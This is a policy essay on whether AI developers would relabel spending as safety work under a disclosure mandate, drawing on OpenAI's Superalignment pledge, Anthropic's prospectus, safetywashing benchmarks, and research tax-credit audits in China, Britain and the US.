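This reply depends on how readers discount the reported figures. If they believed that every lab pads its figure by about the same amount, they could simply subtract that amount. Reporting one more unit would then be worth as much as before, so b wouldn't change and audits would again have no effect on real spending. Readers seem more likely to scale the figures down instead when they can't tell which labs pad the most. They also have to know about the audits, since a job candidate who never looks at the auditor's opinion won't trust the figure any more because of it.

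Audits can also make real safety work more expensive, because researchers have to document what they do. If strict audits raised c from 4 to 5 while b stayed at 4, real spending would fall from 1 unit to 0.8. Adding audits to disclosure therefore increases safety work only if the gain in trust outweighs the cost of the paperwork.

One could also object that disclosure alone gives firms too little incentive to relabel for it to be much of a concern. This seems mostly right when nobody reads the figure, because then nobody acts on it, b is close to zero, and the mandate has almost no effect, good or bad.

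Weak interest from readers makes the increase smaller, but it doesn't change the relabeled fraction, c/(c + k), which doesn't depend on b. If relabeling costs very little, even a small reward can produce a lot of it. With b at 0.1, c at 4 and k at 0.02, the developer relabels 5 units and adds only 0.025 of real spending. A company is in roughly this position if it can raise its share by editing a definition that no law or auditor constrains.

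The value of b also isn't necessarily close to zero. Some companies have cut their greenhouse gas emissions after having to publish them, even though the disclosure rules didn't require any cut. Developers also have little reason to distort a figure when no reward is attached to it. If lawmakers collected safety spending figures for a few years before ranking developers or setting a minimum, they would probably get a less distorted baseline than they could get afterward, provided that developers didn't expect a minimum.

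### What the theory leaves open

We can't determine the sizes of b, c and k for AI developers from theory. Estimating b would require observing what a lab gains in customers, recruits or political goodwill when its published share rises, and no law yet makes labs publish that share. The size of c depends on how quickly good safety projects and people run out, while k depends on how auditors treat doubtful entries, how large the fines are and how likely employees are to speak up. In the model, relabeling could be the main response or a minor one. It accounts for 80 percent of the increase when c is 4 and k is 1, but 20 percent when those values are swapped.

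The relabeled fraction depends only on the ratio of k to c, so a researcher could predict it without knowing all three numbers. A researcher who knew the fraction could also work out the ratio. If a quarter of a reported increase were relabeling, for example, k would be three times c. Economists have measured relabeling among Chinese companies that claimed a tax break for research, so they could calculate a similar ratio there. Applying that ratio to AI labs would be risky, because an outsider probably has more trouble telling safety research from capability research than telling research from office expenses.

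The model also treats every unit of real safety spending as equally good, although some safety research speeds up capabilities, which may matter a great deal. In one of Gan's scenarios, a regulator who must fix the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works could leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator would. Learning whether safety work also advances capabilities would eliminate that gap, but learning whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce it. Gan assumes that the regulator can learn this for free and without error, which no auditor could do with a lab's post-training budget.

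## What AI developers' accounts and claims show

No law has yet required an AI developer to publish its safety share, so nobody has been able to observe how developers respond to such a rule. The evidence consists of a well-known promise, one company's accounts, and several attempts by outsiders to count safety research and staff. All of it dates from a time when developers had little to gain from a high figure and no auditor checked the figures. It can show how much developers' records would allow them to relabel, but not how much they would relabel under a mandate.

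### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over four years, but didn't explain how it would count the 20 percent.

"Secured" could mean the chips OpenAI could already use, or it could include chips that suppliers had agreed to deliver later. The four years are ambiguous too. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, it might have had to give alignment work 20,000 of them for the whole four years, or only a fifth of one year's computing spread over four years, which averages 5,000 chips. On the second reading, it could also have left nearly all of that computing until the final year.

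The pledge was also vague about who would get the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so their compute could count. The announcement came closest to defining the work when it distinguished it from OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models safer and to deal with risks such as misuse and bias. But a method for having one model check another's answers might improve ChatGPT this year and help to oversee a superintelligent system later, and the wording doesn't settle whether compute for that research would count toward the pledge.

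Some readers took the promise to be bigger than it was. Later that month Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, described it as 20 percent of OpenAI's compute resources for the new team. That description omits the date as of which the total was measured and assigns all the pledged compute to one group. Anyone who remembered the pledge this way would have credited OpenAI with more than it promised, and OpenAI could still have answered their complaints by pointing to the narrower wording.

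According to Fortune (2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI never allocated it this compute. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. The Blaze reported that Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had resigned, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time".

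These accounts are fairly strong evidence that the team got less than people expected. They don't prove that OpenAI broke the promise as worded, because other teams' compute could count and the four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI's total compute has surely grown so much since 2023 that it could now supply the whole promised amount from a small share of it. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much compute it has spent on the problem, so outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping the promise.

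OpenAI's pledge provides little evidence about relabeling, because the company had no figure to report and so none to inflate. Any goodwill it earned from the pledge came on the day of the announcement, before it had spent anything. Even an inflated yearly disclosure would have given Fortune's sources a figure to dispute.

Leike's resignation statement also shows that someone with no wish to flatter a company can define safety broadly. He wanted much more of OpenAI's effort to go to security, monitoring, confidentiality and societal impact, as well as to alignment. A developer that counted its security department as safety could quote Leike, who quit because he thought OpenAI was neglecting such work.

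### What Anthropic's accounts leave out

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 before listing its shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) calls it the clearest view yet of how frontier developers pay for their models. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so its figures are probably more reliable than those in a company's blog posts. The cover gives Anthropic's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", so readers might hope to learn how much the company spends on making that development responsible.

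None of the main cost lines in Anthropic's IPO filing is for safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists them as follows: cost of revenue (mainly running Claude for paying customers), research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety researchers' pay and compute are presumably counted under research and development with everyone else's. The table shows Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the compute bill, which is spread across all three lines. The figures for free access and research are its estimates.

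| Use of compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Gan calculates from the same accounts that paying customers took at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere. The equivalent figure for the whole of 2025 was 62 percent. In Gan's model, once research takes more than 64 percent of compute spending, it is cheaper to take extra safety compute from capability research than from customers. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should fund more safety work by slowing its capability research rather than by rationing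 its customers further.

The accounts don't quite establish this. The 73 percent includes free users, Anthropic's own use of Claude and some safety work, and Gan accepts that the true research share could be below 64 percent. If free access cost $640 million, only 66 percent would be left for training, research and internal use together. Everyday use of Claude by Anthropic's staff would then reverse the conclusion if it made up just over 2 percentage points.

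The share of a lab's compute spending that goes to research also changes quickly. Gan cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. A lab with those research shares that devoted a steady 3 percent of all its compute to safety could have truthfully reported that safety's share of research compute rose from 4 to 6 percent.

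It would be hard to add a line for safety spending to these accounts because, according to a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic treats its compute as a "single, fungible pool" and plans and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

This becomes a larger problem when chips in the same pool cost different amounts. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One of the two main causes the company gave was $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts.

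Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute in a quarter, 80 under long-term contracts at $1 each and 20 rented short-term at $2 each, for a total of $120. If safety research uses 6 units and the lab charges every project the average price, safety's share of spending is 6 percent. The share rises to 10 percent if the lab assigns the safety jobs to the short-term chips, and falls to 5 percent if it assigns them to the long-term ones. An auditor would struggle to call any of these figures wrong, since the chips are interchangeable.

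The other item was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching program. If any of the matched donations went to charities that study AI risk, Anthropic might reasonably want to count them as safety spending, though they would not change how it builds its own models.

Anthropic amended the prospectus twice in the following weeks. The November 2 amendment added third-quarter results and filled in most of the blanks, although National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that several remained. Rijo reports that it also added a safety warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. That definition comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. The November 10 amendment added the price range for the shares. The coverage does not mention a safety budget among the additions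 in either amendment.

The second amendment also shows how fast the denominator could grow. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the first half of 2026, its compute spending ran at about $18 billion a year. Payments due differ from accounting expenses, but the comparison suggests roughly a fourfold increase. If Anthropic doubled its safety budget over the same period, its reported safety share would fall by about half.

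The safety line may simply be missing because accounting rules don't require one and companies seldom volunteer one. Anthropic could also prefer not to advertise its safety spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company is trying to sound as normal as possible to investors and is playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That seems partly right, but Anthropic did tell investors about some of those sacrifices. It said that it had delayed releases and limited early access to models so that safety measures could keep up. It had also delayed training a new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

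OpenAI has published nothing comparable. As of late October 2026 it had filed its prospectus only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware, and had put off its listing until 2027. Even the two companies' ordinary cost lines can't yet be compared.

### One week of labeled compute

The closest thing to a published safety share is an estimate that Anthropic made outside the prospectus. According to Gan, the company estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, based on best-effort labels for a single week.

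If training, research and internal use take about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, 6 percent of that is about 4 percent of the total. Six percent of the $5.93 billion in the table is roughly $360 million for half a year. Both conversions are crude because they apply one week's labels to six months of spending and treat everything in that row as research.

A single week could easily be unusual. Suppose safety work normally uses 6 of a lab's 100 units of research compute. If a large training run ends and leaves 40 units idle for a week, safety's share of the compute in use rises to 10 percent. A lab that could choose its reporting week would have an incentive to choose that one.

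Anthropic doesn't seem to have stretched its definition of safety. Its figure of six percent is lower than the 9.1 percent of Gan's hypothetical lab and far below one-third. This is mild evidence that a developer will use a fairly narrow definition when it gains little from a wide one. The figure also gives readers a baseline for later ones. If Anthropic reported 15 percent in the first year of a mandate, readers could ask which jobs had changed and which had only been relabeled, provided that the company had kept the old labels.

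It could easily reach that level by also counting safety monitoring, which takes 6 to 12 percent of its computing resources. If those percentages are of its total compute and the monitoring doesn't overlap with safety research, counting both would raise the safety share from about 4 percent to between 10 and 16 percent. Including monitoring would then change the share more than any plausible error in the labels.

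### Where 150 engineers belong

Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. If so, the engineers were to do different work, so the move was not relabeling in the strict sense. But it is hard to decide whether the new work counts as safety.

Adding all 150 engineers to Glass.ai's disputed count of 119 safety staff at Anthropic would more than double it, to 269.

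There is a good case for counting an engineer's work as safety work if it makes a model's weights harder to steal, but a weak one if it ensures that customers can delete old conversations, unless the rule covers privacy harms. "Reliability" could mean either that the model behaves predictably or that the website stays up, and most engineers with that word in their job title work on the second. A regulator would therefore learn little from a team's name and would need to know what its members did.

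The size of the reported safety staff also depends on how long the move lasts and how staff are counted. If the engineers went back to product work after three months, a headcount taken during those months would include all 150 people, while a count of working time over the year would include 37.5 full-time equivalents.

### When a safety score measures capability

A developer might try to avoid these arguments by reporting that its models did better on safety tests. It could use the improvement to claim that its spending had worked, or to justify calling a project safety research. But a better score may only mean that the model is more capable.

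Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common this was. They began with 12 standard tests of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning, and collected the scores of 26 chat models. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differed most. Each model's capabilities score is that weighted sum:

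capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ,

where B is the table of scaled test scores, with a row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights. This one number captured 70.8 percent of the variation across the 12 tests, because a model that does well at one of them usually does well at the others.

They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and used Spearman correlation to measure how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is identical, and zero means the rankings are unrelated. They did the same with each model's training compute, where they could find or estimate it.

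Scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences closely tracked capability. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, scores had a correlation of 78.7 percent with capability and 79.8 percent with training compute. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the figures were 62.1 and 61.5 percent. This is not very surprising, since people tend to prefer answers from smarter models.

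Ren and colleagues call these numbers high because the capability tests correlate with one another at only 67.5 percent on average. That comparison makes the alignment tests look a little worse than they are, because the 67.5 percent is for pairs of individual tests, while the alignment figures are correlations with a composite score, which is less noisy. Since the composite explains 70.8 percent of the variation in capability scores, a typical capability test must correlate with it at roughly the square root of 0.708, or 84 percent. By that standard, MT-Bench behaves almost like an ordinary capability test, but Chatbot Arena also measures something noticeably different.

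The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has a capabilities score of 4.58, compared with 1.10 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A developer that trained the larger model could expect a higher MT-Bench score without doing any alignment research, and could then present the gain as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. If the developer also booked the cost of the larger training run as safety spending, it would be relabeling capabilities spending.

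Many of the study's safety tests correlated highly with model capability, but some did not, and the researchers found it hard to predict which would. A test could have a negative correlation, meaning that more capable models tend to score as less safe. One would expect this of a test that rewarded models for not knowing how to build weapons. The researchers treat anything below 40 percent as low, but they warn that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that gave models random scores would have one too.

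A high correlation also doesn't prove that a piece of research was useless for safety. It describes differences between models, and a new technique might still improve a model's score on a correlated test without making the model more capable. Sometimes extra capability itself makes a model safer, since a model that understands its instructions causes fewer accidents. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and developers have since replaced them, so the exact percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

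### Counting papers and staff

Outsiders have also tried to estimate safety effort from what companies publish. Finke studied the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. For each title, a language model estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and estimated how the share of each company's publications that were about safety had changed over time.

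Rounding each paper's probability of being about safety to 0 or 100 percent can distort counts of dual-use research. If a company published ten papers that each had a 40 percent chance of being about safety, the best estimate would be four safety papers, but the rounded count would be zero. If the company gave the same research slightly more safety-related titles and each probability rose to 60 percent, the count would be ten.

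*How much of AI labs' research is safety* found a declining safety share at Anthropic, but Finke is cautious about this result. The main fault Finke acknowledges is that the study counts every publication equally, although a blog post at one company and a paper at another may represent very different amounts of work. Finke suggests counting research papers instead of blog posts, and perhaps weighting them by the number of authors. These changes would help, but weighting by authors would let developers easily raise their score by adding a few names to each safety paper.

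Staff counts avoid that problem but have others. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four developers, less than 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. That share is close to the estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and to the 4 percent of compute implied by Anthropic's labels. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the staff share is measured against all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, while the publication estimate covers the whole field and the compute figure comes from one company in one week.

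These counts would be more useful if two people classified the same papers or jobs separately and reported how often they agreed. If they agreed on interpretability research but often disagreed on post-training, a regulator would know where a legal definition needed the most work. It would also be worth classifying papers and jobs before any mandate takes effect. Researchers could save today's abstracts and job descriptions, apply the same rule to them and to later ones, and check whether companies had changed their work or only how they described it.

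## Evidence from research tax credits

Many governments cut a company's taxes if it spends money on research. The tax authority has to separate research from ordinary business costs, but the company knows far better what its staff were doing. A regulator checking the share of spending that an AI developer reports as safety would face much the same problem. Economists were already worried in the 1980s about companies relabeling ordinary costs as research, and they and the tax authorities have since measured some of it.

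### A tax cut for research in China

China's InnoCom program lowers the corporate income tax rate to 15 percent for companies that qualify as high-tech. The standard rate for domestic companies was 33 percent until 2008, when the government cut it to 25 percent. Before 2008, a company had to spend at least 5 percent of its sales on research and development to qualify. The 2008 reform changed the minimum to 6 percent for companies with sales below 50 million yuan (about $8 million), 4 percent for those with sales between 50 million and 200 million yuan, and 3 percent for those with sales above 200 million yuan. The rule works like a minimum requirement for safety spending, except that it rewards compliance with a tax cut instead of punishing violations with a fine.

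The tax saving can be very large compared with the spending needed to get it. Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan, a taxable profit of 100 million and a research budget of 29 million. Reporting another 1 million of research would bring it to 3 percent of sales and save it about 10 million in tax, provided that it meets the program's other conditions. The saving is the same whether the company hires more researchers or relabels some of its travel spending as research.

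Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing companies a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies clearly bunched just above the threshold for their size, which was 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones. No group bunched at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned companies showed no clear bunching before 2008, when they already had low tax rates. After the reform took away that advantage, they bunched at 3 percent like other large companies. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the tax cut.

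To measure the size of the response, the researchers had to estimate how much research companies would have reported without the program. They sorted companies into narrow bins by research intensity (research as a fraction of sales) and counted the companies in each. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts:

cⱼ = β₀ + β₁dⱼ + β₂dⱼ² + … + βₚdⱼᵖ + γⱼ + error,

where cⱼ is the number of companies in bin j and dⱼ is the research intensity of that bin. The γⱼ term applies only to bins near the threshold, where companies might have responded to the tax cut, and it keeps those bins from affecting the curve. The curve's values there give the expected counts without the program. If it predicts 100 companies just below the threshold and 80 just above, but the records show 60 and 120, then about 40 companies moved up to qualify.

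This method suggests that the program raised reported research in 2011 by about 25 percent among large companies near the threshold, 17 percent among medium ones and 10 percent among small ones. Half of the large companies and 80 percent of the small ones that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it, probably because they couldn't meet the other conditions, such as employing enough graduates.

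### How much of the Chinese research was relabeled

Bunching alone doesn't show whether companies did more research. Chen and colleagues could investigate this because Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with office equipment, business travel and administrative salaries. If a company relabels some of its travel costs as research, its reported research spending rises and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount.

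In the records, other administrative expenses drop abruptly at the threshold for each size of company. At large companies the drop equals 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The drop could have an innocent explanation, since a company might cut its travel budget to pay for research or start to count research it had previously overlooked. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, most of their estimates barely changed, though a larger genuine share would presumably matter more.

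They then built a model in which each company chooses how much research to do and how much to relabel, and fitted it to the data. They estimate that 24.2 percent of all reported research was relabeled. The relabeled share of the increase caused by the program must be higher.

A rough calculation suggests that about 70 percent of the increase in reported research was relabeling. The model implies that the median participating company raised its real research by 16.4 percent. A company that reports 100 yuan of research, of which 76 are real, would therefore have spent about 65 without the program. Its reported research rose by 35 yuan, and 24 of those were relabeling. This calculation mixes an average with a median and assumes that the company relabeled nothing beforehand, so the true fraction could be quite different. In the earlier model, a fraction of 70 percent would put k at a little under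 half of c.

The share of reported research that was relabeled ranged from 4.3 percent for a company at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent for one at the ninetieth. Most of this variation came from how hard it was for each company to expand its research, and those with few good projects relabeled more. If AI developers behaved the same way, the heaviest relabeling would come from those without an established safety team, which are probably also the ones readers most need to know about.

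With the threshold at 6 percent, lowering the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 percent also raised the relabeled fraction by almost 10 percentage points in the researchers' simulations. In the simple model earlier, where every developer had the same costs, the relabeled fraction didn't depend on the size of the reward. In China, though, a bigger tax cut would draw in companies with worse research opportunities and more reason to relabel.

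Chen and colleagues also looked for manipulation of sales, the denominator of research intensity, and found none. Chinese companies can't easily hide sales because their invoices go to the tax authority through the value-added tax system. Managers also don't want to appear to be selling less. An AI developer's audited total spending may be about as hard to understate. Its research compute is much easier to understate, because no customer or supplier reports how much of the developer's computing went to research.

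The Chinese results somewhat support floors. In the simulations, an ordinary tax credit, which pays for every unit of research, gets more research for the money than a threshold does when relabeling is difficult. When relabeling is easy, a threshold can do better, because the government has fewer claims to audit and can examine each more closely. This advantage would be small for AI safety, because a regulator could audit all of the few frontier developers under either rule.

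### Random audits in Britain

British companies can claim tax relief for projects that seek an advance in science or technology and deal with an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily resolve. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used to think that most of the relief went to such projects. Its published estimate for 2020–21 put error and fraud at 3.6 percent of the total (HMRC, 2023).

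It then picked 500 of that year's claims from small and medium-sized companies at random and had compliance officers audit each one in full. Together with a separate estimate for large companies, the audits raised the figure to 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion. In the scheme for smaller companies, the figure was 24.4 percent. Tax Policy Associates' *The UK has lost up to £10bn in the R&D tax relief* (2024) gives rates of around 1 percent for fraud and 3 percent for error across the whole British tax system.

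A tax authority that examines only suspicious claims can't learn how many of the others are wrong. A safety auditor who looked only at the oddest entries in a developer's ledger would have the same problem.

A common error in research tax credit claims is to include spending that wasn't part of any qualifying research. Not all error is relabeling, since the total also includes fake companies and simple mistakes. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) describes a second round of random audits, on claims from 2021–22. About 30 percent of the claims involved no qualifying research, and another 21 percent came from companies that had done some but claimed too much. Examiners found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

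Many claimants may have sincerely believed that their work was research. HMRC gives the example of a small restaurant whose tax agent says that developing recipes counts. The restaurant receives £4,000, of which the agent keeps £1,600, and a year later the restaurant has to repay the full £4,000 with interest. Among real hotels and restaurants, 91 percent of the value of claims was wrong, compared with 15 percent in manufacturing. But agents can't be the whole explanation, because the error rate was 28 percent for claims made with a specialist research agent and 21 percent for claims made without one.

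Experience and size seem to matter more. Companies claiming for the first time got 64 percent of the value wrong, compared with 21 percent for those that had claimed before. The rate was only 12 percent for companies that had spent over £1 million. The 64 percent figure is a bad sign for a new safety disclosure, because every developer would be reporting for the first time. But frontier developers are large companies with professional accountants, so they should at least make fewer honest mistakes than small companies do.

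The government responded with many reforms. Since August 2023, companies have had to file online, describe their research projects, and name both a responsible officer and any agent who helped. Before then, about half of claimants sent no supporting information. The number of HMRC staff checking research claims rose from around 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500, and the share of claims they checked reached 17 percent in 2023–24.

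The table shows HMRC's estimates of error and fraud in all research relief. The 2022–23 figure is the revised one in the National Audit Office's *HMRC accounts 2024-25 C&AG’s report*, and later figures come from HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*. The methods changed somewhat over the period.

| Year | Share of relief | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
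| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £0.76 billion |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £0.49 billion |
| 2024–25 (projection) | 5.3% | £0.44 billion |
| 2025–26 (projection) | 5.3% | £0.48 billion |

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. HMRC's range for 2023–24 is 3.8 to 11.1 percent. The estimate for smaller companies rests on a third random sample of 350 claims, all made after the new information requirement took effect. Examiners had finished checking 334 and found something wrong in 109, or a third. The claims covered accounting periods that ended before April 2023, when the government made the relief for smaller companies less generous, so that cut can't explain the lower error rate. The extra staff and the new form are more likely explanations, though the figures don't separate their effects.

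The estimate for large companies is less reliable. HMRC puts their error rate at about 1.3 percent in its projections, against 11 percent for smaller companies. But the large-company figure comes from desk reviews of 106 claims, which are less thorough than the full audits that smaller companies went through. Before those reviews, HMRC had no sample of large companies' claims and relied on assumptions. Large companies may well be more careful, particularly as HMRC assigns a manager to each of about 2,000 of them, but some of the difference could come from lighter checking.

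Stricter enforcement had drawbacks. In 2023–24 the average check took 246 days, and complaints doubled to 423. HMRC decided 475 complaints that year, including some from the year before, and upheld 207. The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021–22 to 65,690 for 2022–23. Some honest companies may have stopped claiming, but the value of claims fell most among companies with very little research spending and in sectors such as hospitality, which suggests that many of the lost claims would have been invalid.

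The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts* reports that Britain's public auditor again qualified his opinion because of error and fraud in research relief and Child Benefit. This means he declined to confirm that all the money had gone where Parliament intended. He has qualified his opinion over research relief every year since 2019–20. He has treated a rate of error and fraud above 1 percent as too high, but is now considering a higher limit because getting below 1 percent might cost more than it saved. If hundreds of specialist staff can't get the rate that low at a reasonable cost, a regulator of safety spending should expect a fair amount of error too.

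The results also arrive slowly. HMRC's audited estimate for 2025–26 will most likely appear in its accounts for 2028–29. AI developers would have released several generations of models by then.

### How American examiners test a claim

Research must pass a four-part test to qualify for the US federal tax credit, as The Tax Adviser's *R&D tax credits* explains. The company must be trying to resolve an uncertainty about how to develop or improve a product or process. The work must rely on a hard science, such as engineering or computer science. It must aim to create or improve a "business component", which can be almost anything the company sells or uses, including software. And substantially all of the work must be a process of experimentation, in which the company compares alternatives by modeling, simulation or trial and error.

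Much of a lab's safety research would probably pass this test, and so would much of its capability research. The test distinguishes research from routine work, so it might keep content moderation out of a safety figure. It wouldn't help classify post-training, which is clearly research. An examiner would have to ask what the post-training was for to decide whether it was safety work.

According to the Internal Revenue Service's *Audit Techniques Guide* (2005), examiners usually reject research tax credit claims for the pay of secretaries, in-house lawyers working on patents, and supervisors above the first line of management. They scrutinize "prototypes", since a company can apply the word to ordinary equipment. They also reject electricity bills unless the company proves that its research used an extraordinary amount, and comparing a laboratory's use with that of an office building of a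 given size isn't enough. A safety auditor could use similar rules, for example by letting a developer count the metered power used by a safety experiment but not a share of the data center's bill based on headcount.

Staff time has caused the most trouble. Many companies multiply a department's wages by a manager's estimate of the share of time spent on research. In its *Research Credit Claims Audit Techniques Guide (RCCATG)* (2008), the IRS tells examiners not to accept such estimates without support, and notes that some of the managers had not worked in the department during the years in question.

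In the Eustace case, which the guide uses as a model, a software company with 450 employees originally claimed no credit. A new tax manager later interviewed some of the staff, listed the salaries of 227 people he thought qualified, and filed amended returns. The Tax Court called the reconstruction "unreliable, inaccurate, incomplete, and wholly insufficient" and refused to estimate a reasonable share itself. A developer that asked its managers how much of their teams' time went to safety would be using roughly the method the court rejected.

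The American credit rewards increases in research, so companies also have an incentive to understate their earlier spending. The law therefore requires them to count the same kinds of cost in all the years being compared. IRS guidance cites a company that claimed the credit for certain projects but had destroyed its records of similar projects from the earlier years. A court disallowed the credit because nobody could tell whether the company's research had increased. The same rule would be valuable for safety spending. A developer that added post-training to its definition would have to recalculate its earlier figures too, and most of the apparent increase would disappear.

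More paperwork doesn't always settle a research credit claim. In one case that The Tax Adviser describes, a construction company's owner supplied over 100,000 pages of documents. The IRS audited the claims for four years and then argued that the original form had been too vague. An appeals court sided with the owner on that point.

The IRS has since redesigned Form 6765, on which companies claim the credit, to collect more of the relevant facts at the start. In effect, companies must state what they were making, why the work qualifies and what each project cost. For a time, the IRS also required refund claims to name the people who did each activity and say what each person was trying to discover. It stopped requiring those two items at filing in June 2024, though examiners can still ask for them in an audit.

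Project-level reporting makes relabeling harder because each dollar has to belong to some describable piece of work, but it is a poor fit for companies that don't organize their work into stable projects. Software teams often work in sprints of two to four weeks and use what they learn in one to decide what to do in the next. AI labs work in much the same way. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG write in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Keeps Focus on R&D Tax Credit Even as Agency Staff Shrinks* (2026) that working in sprints makes a software team's experimentation harder to evaluate, and that some examiners now want direct proof of every aspect of a project. KPMG advises companies on these claims, so it has some interest in making them sound difficult, but the problem seems real.

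### Financial accounts as an anchor

Starting from a company's audited accounts might solve much of this. If an auditor has already confirmed what a developer spent on research, a regulator could take that figure as the upper limit and ask how much of it was for safety.

This would make some kinds of relabeling harder. A developer that records its moderators' pay as a cost of serving customers couldn't easily also count it as safety research, because it would have to move the pay into the research line, where investors might notice. It would also be harder to invent spending or to report one total to investors and another to the regulator.

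But an audited research total doesn't show which research was for safety. The IRS found that most accounting systems record what a company spent but not whether the work met the legal definition of research. It prefers accounts organized by project to those organized by department, which often don't connect a cost to any particular research. For AI developers, the most tempting items to relabel, such as post-training and robustness work, are already counted as research, so tying the safety figure to the research total would not stop developers from counting them as safety.

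The Chinese study could detect relabeling because it had figures for both research and adjacent expenses, which suggests a better way to use accounts. If a developer published only its safety spending, readers couldn't tell whether a rise from $200 million to $500 million was new spending or relabeling. If it also published its spending on post-training, security and other research, and one of those fell by $300 million in the same year, readers would have reason to ask whether existing costs had been relabeled. The fall wouldn't prove relabeling, since the staff might really have moved to different work.

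### Real research from imperfect credits

The program in China increased real research despite the relabeling. Chen and colleagues estimate that even the tenth-percentile participant raised its real research by 10.4 percent, and the ninetieth-percentile participant by 29 percent. They also estimate that doubling a company's real research makes it 9 percent more productive, which is within the range that earlier studies found, mostly in richer countries. This productivity gain would be hard to explain if the extra research were only relabeled spending.

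It is less clear whether the program was worth its cost. They calculate that it did more good than harm only if other companies also gained enough from the new research, though earlier studies often find gains that large.

Relabeling also led people to underestimate what research achieves. The authors conclude that reported research in China seemed to produce unusually little growth because part of it wasn't research. Inflated safety figures could similarly mislead people. If a developer tripled its reported safety spending by relabeling and its models kept causing as many accidents, somebody would probably conclude that safety research doesn't work.

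The British audits are weaker evidence that the relief increased research. In 2023–24 about 94 percent of the relief seems to have gone to qualifying research, but some of the companies that received it would have done the same research anyway. An audited safety share would have the same limitation, since an auditor could confirm that work was for safety without knowing whether the disclosure rule had caused any of it.

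### Where the parallel breaks down

The biggest difference is that a disclosure mandate, unlike a research credit, doesn't pay cash, so developers would probably relabel less than Chinese companies did for a 10-point tax cut. The proposed tax credit for safety research would be much closer to these cases.

On the other hand, tax authorities can demand records, recover money and impose penalties, and they have decades of court rulings about what counts as research. A new regulator of safety spending would start with none of those rulings and perhaps few of those powers. Both the reward for relabeling and the risk of getting caught would probably be lower for safety disclosures, so the Chinese and British rates could either overstate or understate how much AI developers would relabel.

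A definition of safety spending would also be harder to apply. A tax examiner can often tell a research project from a restaurant's new menu by reading a description of the work, but a description would seldom be enough to tell safety research from capability research.

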